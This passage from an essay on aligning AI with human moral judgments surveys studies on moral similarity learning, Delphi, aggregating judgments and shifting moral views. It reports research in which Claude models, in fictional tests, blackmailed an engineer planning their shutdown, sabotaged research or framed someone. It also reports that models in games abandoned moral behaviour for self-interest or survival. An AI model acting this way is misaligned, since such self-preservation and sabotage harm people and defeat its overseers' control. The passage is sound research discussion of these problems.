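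A tougher test would give the system strong reasons to abandon its moral aims. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put language models in repeated games where moral behaviour conflicted with self-interest or survival. None behaved morally throughout, and they did especially badly when an opponent behaved in morally questionable ways. These models had not been trained on moral formulas, so the results show what such training would need to fix but not whether it would succeed.

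### Learning from human-like similarities

A system could learn only which acts people consider similar, rather than a complete model of how they judge. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied this with 50 short descriptions of acts, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of acts were. Another 200 rated the acts from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, fairness and honesty.

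The researchers then simulated an agent that had to learn these ratings. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten available acts and received that act's average human rating, with some noise, as its reward. It used a fixed table of similarities to predict the ratings of other acts. For example, if its table listed stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi driver as similar, and stealing a quarter received a low rating, the agent would expect a low rating for refusing to pay. The tables came from 20 language models. The agent learned from 25 of the acts and then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

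Agents with more human-like tables generally chose better among the new acts. For morality, the correlation between how closely an agent's table matched the human one and the agent's average rating was 0.63. It rose to 0.77 when the comparison included only similarities between old and new acts. When the researchers gradually moved each table towards the human one, performance improved. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because language models with human-like tables could also differ from the others in other ways.

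A control experiment shows how much the choice of similarities matters. One agent used people's similarity ratings, and another treated acts as similar if their descriptions had similar lengths. When the reward was morality, they performed as follows on the new acts:

| Similarities | Average morality rating | Bad choices in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 71 | 18 |
| Length of description | 52 | 438 |

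A bad choice here is an act rated below 50. Human similarities did not help with everything. When agents learned how difficult acts were, those with more human-like tables did no better on new acts, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person.

This supports building some human psychology into a learner, especially when feedback is scarce. But the agent's reward was the actual human rating, so it had no faulty moral score to exploit. The benefit may also be small for language models that already know a lot about human morality. When nine of them did the task directly, most averaged less than one immoral choice while learning, which left little room for improvement.

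### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Training can also include explanations of why an act is right. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training on good behaviour alone. The paper came from Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude. Earlier tests had put Claude in fictional situations where it could protect itself or reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in an average of 22% of cases across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

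The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI behaved well. They then generated new responses with instructions that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instructions before training. The AI still behaved well in these examples, but it was more likely to discuss its values and obligations. In a third dataset, the AI faced no dilemma of its own and instead advised users who did. These are the results:

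| Training data | Size (tokens) | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More situations with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice without the final revision | – | 19% |

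In the final revision, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step the advice barely helped, so the format alone can't explain the improvement. Training on the advice also led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour than training on situations that resembled the test. Training on such situations can lower the measured rate of bad behaviour without making the model much safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained without situations like those in the test.

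Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, with no examples of the AI answering users, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

It is less clear how far the benefits of training on reasons extend. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge they do not fully understand why their methods work and that their tests cover a limited set of situations. A model trained on the constitution documents also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what it thinks itself, which suggests it had not fully adopted the character the documents describe.

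These experiments are only indirect evidence for using cognitive models, because none of the training data came from one. Claude wrote the explanations to fit a document that states what Anthropic wants, whereas a cognitive model describes how people judge. The explanations could also be flexible and detailed in ways an equation cannot. If explanations help mainly because they are rich and varied, thousands of examples generated from the universalization formula might help very little.

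A direct test would be to train four copies of a language model on the same human verdicts. The first would get only the verdicts, the second would also get explanations generated from a cognitive model, and the third would get explanations that people wrote freely. The fourth would get explanations taken from unrelated cases, to check whether extra text helps regardless of its content. Researchers could then compare the copies on unfamiliar dilemmas. They could also use each copy to score hundreds of possible plans and ask people to judge the plan it ranked highest, which would show whether any of the explanations made the score safer to maximise.

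## Should an AI aim at what people judge right?

Cognitive models of moral judgment describe only what people judge to be right. A model can correctly predict that 68% of people approve of an act even if the act is wrong. But when developers use the model's output as a reward, people's judgments become the standard for the AI system's behavior. If most people share a prejudice, a perfectly accurate model will predict the prejudiced verdict, and training will reward the system for acting on it.

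Labelled preferences have the same problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that if most annotators overlook certain forms of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm. The objection applies to any target that developers fit to people's uncorrected judgments, so it is no reason to prefer labels to a cognitive model.

### The dispute over Delphi

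Delphi, the model of crowdsourced moral judgments, provoked an argument about whether an AI should aim at what people judge right. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million judgments. On new examples it gave the human answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. It accepted killing a bear to save a child, but not to please a child.

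Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object that a system that answers moral questions is prescribing, whatever its developers intend. Conflicting judgments help describe a population, but a system that gives a single answer has to override some of them. Delphi also mixed morality with other kinds of advice. It called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is unwise rather than immoral. Nobody is clearly accountable for its verdicts, because the crowd workers whose judgments it learned from have no control over them. Talat's team prefers specific safety features, noting that a seat belt needs no understanding of ethics to protect people.

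In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues say they aim only to describe people's moral common sense, and that prescriptive conclusions would need further arguments. They accept that crowdsourced judgments contain shared prejudices, and want to correct these prejudices using general principles of justice. They also argue that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, for example when they screen job applications, and that regulation and human supervision can't catch every harm.

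This defence is fair for Delphi as research but weak for Delphi as a learning target. Some of Delphi's developers also helped to build GALAD, the game-playing agent whose language model learned less from actions that Delphi classified as bad. GALAD's training used a description of what people would call bad to set what the agent should avoid, without the further arguments for doing so.

### Matching present judgments

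There is still a case for aiming at what people now think. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argue that ethicists have not agreed on the true principles, so a society's combined opinions are a reasonable substitute. They also cite the suggestion that combining many people's views cancels out individual mistakes.

Averaging does remove mistakes that differ from person to person. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the truth. Talat and colleagues consider it a category error to treat morality like this, because nobody can put a moral question on a scale. But even if moral questions have correct answers, averaging does nothing about mistakes that people share. If $b$ is the shared error, $s$ is the typical size of individual errors and $n$ is the number of people,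 the typical error of the average is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

If people share an error of 10 points and each also has an individual error of 20, one person's judgment is typically off by 22 points, the average of 100 people's judgments by 10.2, and the average of a million by 10.

The best reply is that any correction also depends on somebody's judgment, and the public may have little reason to trust a few developers more than itself. Developers can also limit the damage by using public opinion only as a last resort. Noothigattu's team would consult their model only when a self-driving car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

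### Correcting the judgments

A model with visible parts should make some errors easier to correct. If a model of how people decide who gets a kidney contained a weight on the patient's race, anyone reading it could object, and developers could set the weight to zero. In a neural network, the same prejudice might be spread over thousands of numbers.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, propose a general procedure for corrections. It adapts reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit. In computational reflective equilibrium, the principles are written as code or equations, and the judgments come from representative samples of experts and the public. Researchers look for cases where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise one of them, and test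 again.

Their example is a rule that gives priority to kidney patients in good general health. Poverty tends to cause extra health problems, so the rule could disadvantage poorer patients. To see how a correction might go, suppose that 100 poorer and 100 richer patients need a kidney, and 100 kidneys are available. Sixty of the poorer patients and 20 of the richer ones have another major health problem. The hospital draws lots among the patients who have none:

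| Rule | Poorer patients in the draw | Richer patients in the draw | Kidneys for poorer patients | Kidneys for richer patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude anyone with another major health problem | 40 | 80 | 33 | 67 |
| Exclude only those whose problem would make the transplant fail sooner | 70 | 90 | 44 | 56 |

People might support the original rule in the abstract but reject a result of 33 kidneys to 67. The researchers then ask why health mattered and conclude that a transplant should last, so they revise the rule to count only health problems that affect how long it lasts. If half of the health problems in each group don't, poorer patients get 44 kidneys instead of 33. The researchers must then decide whether to accept the remaining gap or revise the rule again.

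Reading the original rule would not have exposed the problem, because the rule does not include income. The researchers had to look at who received kidneys, which they could also have done with a neural network. Once they found the problem, they could see what to change in the rule, so a model's visible parts may be more useful for removing errors than for finding them.

A serious weakness of the method is that people's principles and judgments can fit together and still be terrible, as a committed slaveholder's might. Its defenders can reply that the method also requires consistency with scientific knowledge and keeps adding new test cases. These checks should remove prejudices that depend on false beliefs but may leave others in place.

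Somebody also has to decide whose judgment to follow when people disagree. A German commission set up in 2016 prohibited self-driving cars from choosing between victims by age, although the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. Awad and colleagues discuss aiming at what the public would think without ignorance, confusion or bias. For example, most people don't know how much pain dialysis involves and might judge differently if they did. Correcting ignorance is fairly uncontroversial, but bias is harder to correct because, as with the tired transplant coordinator, people's answers alone don't show which influences are errors.

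### Agreements, roles and written principles

Aiming at what people would agree to is different from aiming at what most of them think. It gives an AI a reason to reject a popular prejudice, because the people harmed by the prejudice would not accept it. But an imagined agreement can build in an unfair starting point. Suppose two people can share $100 if they make a deal, and without one the first would get $60 and the second nothing. The contractualist formula chooses the split that maximizes the product of their gains, which gives $80 to the person who was already better off. People may also fail to agree at all.

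Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreements could start from a fair bargaining position, or rest on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. If people can't agree, they can limit the damage by using separate AI systems where those systems hardly affect others, and trying to negotiate minimum safety standards for other systems. But "fair" and "reasonable" are moral terms too, so a developer needs some view of fairness before simulating the agreement.

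They propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, instead of with anybody's preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what the user values, leaves hard choices to the user and may refuse to help harm others. This greatly reduces how much a system has to learn about morality. Kidney-matching software, for example, could apply published criteria impartially and refer unusual cases to doctors, without a general theory of whose life to save.

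One objection is that roles can be unjust, since a society that discriminates may regard discrimination as part of a loan officer's job. Zhi-Xuan's team propose that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate its standards, and they argue that people can agree on norms for one role more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Cognitive models could still help by predicting which standards people would accept, but they would then be evidence about the target instead of the target itself.

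Developers can also write the principles down, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution. A written principle is openly prescriptive, so nobody can mistake it for a survey result. Outsiders can criticise it, and the company can revise it without collecting new labels. In constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions.

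Written principles still need interpretation. A language model learns what "harmful" means largely from human text and human labels, so the prejudices that the principles were meant to exclude can return through the meanings of their words. The best reply is that critics can compare the system's behaviour with a published text, which they can rarely do with fitted weights. Another objection is that the company chooses the principles, and some projects address this by collecting principles from the public.

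### Whose weights?

Most of these targets require someone to combine judgments from people who disagree. Suppose patient A would gain 10 more years of life than patient B, and B has waited 5 years longer than A. Three invented people score the patients as follows:

| Person | Points per extra year of life | Points per extra year of waiting | A's score | B's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
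| Dana | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.5 | A |
| Eli | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Farah | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 7.5 | B |
| **Average weights** | **0.23** | **0.73** | **2.3** | **3.7** | **B** |

Patient A wins a vote by two to one, but patient B wins if a developer averages the weights. If the developer keeps three separate models and picks one at random for each decision, patient A gets the kidney two-thirds of the time. A system with separate models could also report the disagreement and leave the decision to a person.

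Farah's weight is so large that it determines the averaged model's choice. She may care more than the others, but in a fitted choice model larger weights can also reflect more consistent answers. If the developer first divides Farah's weight by three, so that everyone's weights have the same overall size, the averaged model chooses A. The choice of scale, which looks like a technical detail, therefore determines who gets the kidney.

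"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" describes a system that averages model weights instead of holding a vote on each case. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 1.3 million Moral Machine participants, then averaged the weights because running every model would take too long when a car is in an emergency. The averaged model chose the same option as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. So cases like Farah's seem to be rare in those data.

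Agreement with a vote does not make the result fair to minorities, though. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a population with two groups, each of which is united in its views. For a minority of 30%, their equations give these results when everyone reports their weights honestly:

| Share of all cases on which the groups disagree | Share of disputes the minority wins under averaging |
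|---|---|
| 50% | 26% |
| 67% | 21% |
| 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. Voting on each case would be even worse for the minority, because a united majority would win every dispute. Picking a random person's model would give the minority exactly 30%, and nobody could gain by lying about their views. But one person's eccentric opinion would sometimes decide who lives.

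Averaging also rewards dishonesty, because the majority can exaggerate its weights to cancel out the minority's. Feffer and colleagues prove that if the two groups reach a stable outcome in which each reports one fixed set of weights, the majority wins every dispute. Their proof assumes that people report weights directly. Noothigattu's team inferred weights from answers to dilemmas, a method that would be harder, though not impossible, for a group to manipulate.

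Reward models face these problems too. Developers usually pool labels from many annotators, and Zhi-Xuan's team cite a proof that this is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points based on how highly each voter ranks it. The choice of voters also matters. Anyone could visit the Moral Machine website, whereas a related project on distributing donated food asked a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Models of these participants predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy, partly because many of them answered up to 100 questions. Developers could also give extra weight to the people most at risk of harm, or a veto to those whose rights are at stake.

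### When people would rather flip a coin

Surveys that force a choice also hide whether an even split reflects disagreement or a shared view that the options are equal. Suppose 50 people in one town firmly favour patient A and 50 firmly favour patient B. In another town, all 100 people think the patients have equal claims and would flip a coin. A forced choice would split both towns roughly evenly, so a reward model would give the patients equal scores in each. Those scores would not show that a lottery would satisfy everyone in the second town but no one in the first.

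A system that maximises the score makes matters worse. If 51% of people choose A over B, the fitted score for A is slightly higher, so the system always gives the kidney to patients like A over patients like B, even though people were almost evenly divided.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models from 2024 and 2025 the same 14 pairs of patients that people had judged in an earlier study, and repeated the set 60 times per model. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers. The language models did so in between 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of theirs.

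That comparison mostly concerns disagreement, because one system answering 60 times is more like one person than like 60 people. The evidence about indecision comes from a version that included an option to flip a coin. People used that option across most of the pairs, while the language models rarely did. Offering other ways to avoid choosing, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference for most of the models.

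The models also tended to base their choices on a single feature. In another set of comparisons, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People usually did too, except when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. A system that ranks one feature above all others finds few cases close, so it rarely has reason to be undecided.

Dickerson's team then fine-tuned four smaller language models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. When a coin flip was allowed, the best of them, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 45% accuracy to 66%, about the same as a small neural network trained only on these choices. The fine-tuned models started to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were on pairs where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the flips that people made. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because if different people hesitate over different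 pairs, a single model for everybody can't predict each person's coin flips.

A cognitive model can represent indecision, for example by predicting a coin flip whenever two patients' scores are closer than some threshold. The threshold adds one number to fit, and a developer can check whether it makes sense. But not every hesitation should be preserved. In Fetzer's report for Penn State, *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggests that people may express indecision because they don't want to accept agency. An AI system could copy that reluctance or treat it as a sign that a human committee should decide, and the survey answers don't show which is better.

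### When moral views change

Suppose 40% of people approve of some practice today, and approval rises by two percentage points a year. A filter that permits whatever most people approve of should begin to allow the practice after five years. If developers never refit it, it will still block the practice after fifteen, when 70% approve. People who rely on the system might also take its verdicts as guidance, which could slow the rise in approval.

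Talat and colleagues argue that open, persistent disagreement changed views such as the justification of slavery in the nineteenth-century United States and homophobia in the twentieth century. A target fitted to average opinion counts dissent as error. In a society that accepted slavery, an accurate model of the average person would have marked abolitionists' judgments as mistakes, and each round of training would have pushed the system away from those judgments. Modeling abolitionists separately would at least have preserved their view.

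Regular refitting solves only part of the problem, since the model would track a growing prejudice as closely as a shrinking one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish changes that come from learning or reflection from those that come from drift or from adapting to oppressive conditions. An AI system could even cause the change, by nudging people towards values that are easier to satisfy. Deciding which changes to follow requires a standard beyond the new survey answers.

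A cognitive model that captures people's reasons has the advantage that it can be adjusted when the facts change. Suppose people favour patients who have waited longer because dialysis is dangerous, and dialysis then becomes much safer. If the model includes the danger, updating that fact can lower the importance of waiting, whereas researchers would need a new survey to correct a model that contains only a weight on waiting time.

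The largest moral changes would be harder to accommodate. When people start to care about someone they used to ignore, a model built earlier may have no input for that person's interests. The model would still produce confident outputs, and collecting new answers to the old questions would not reveal the missing input. Somebody would have to object, and the developers would have to add it.
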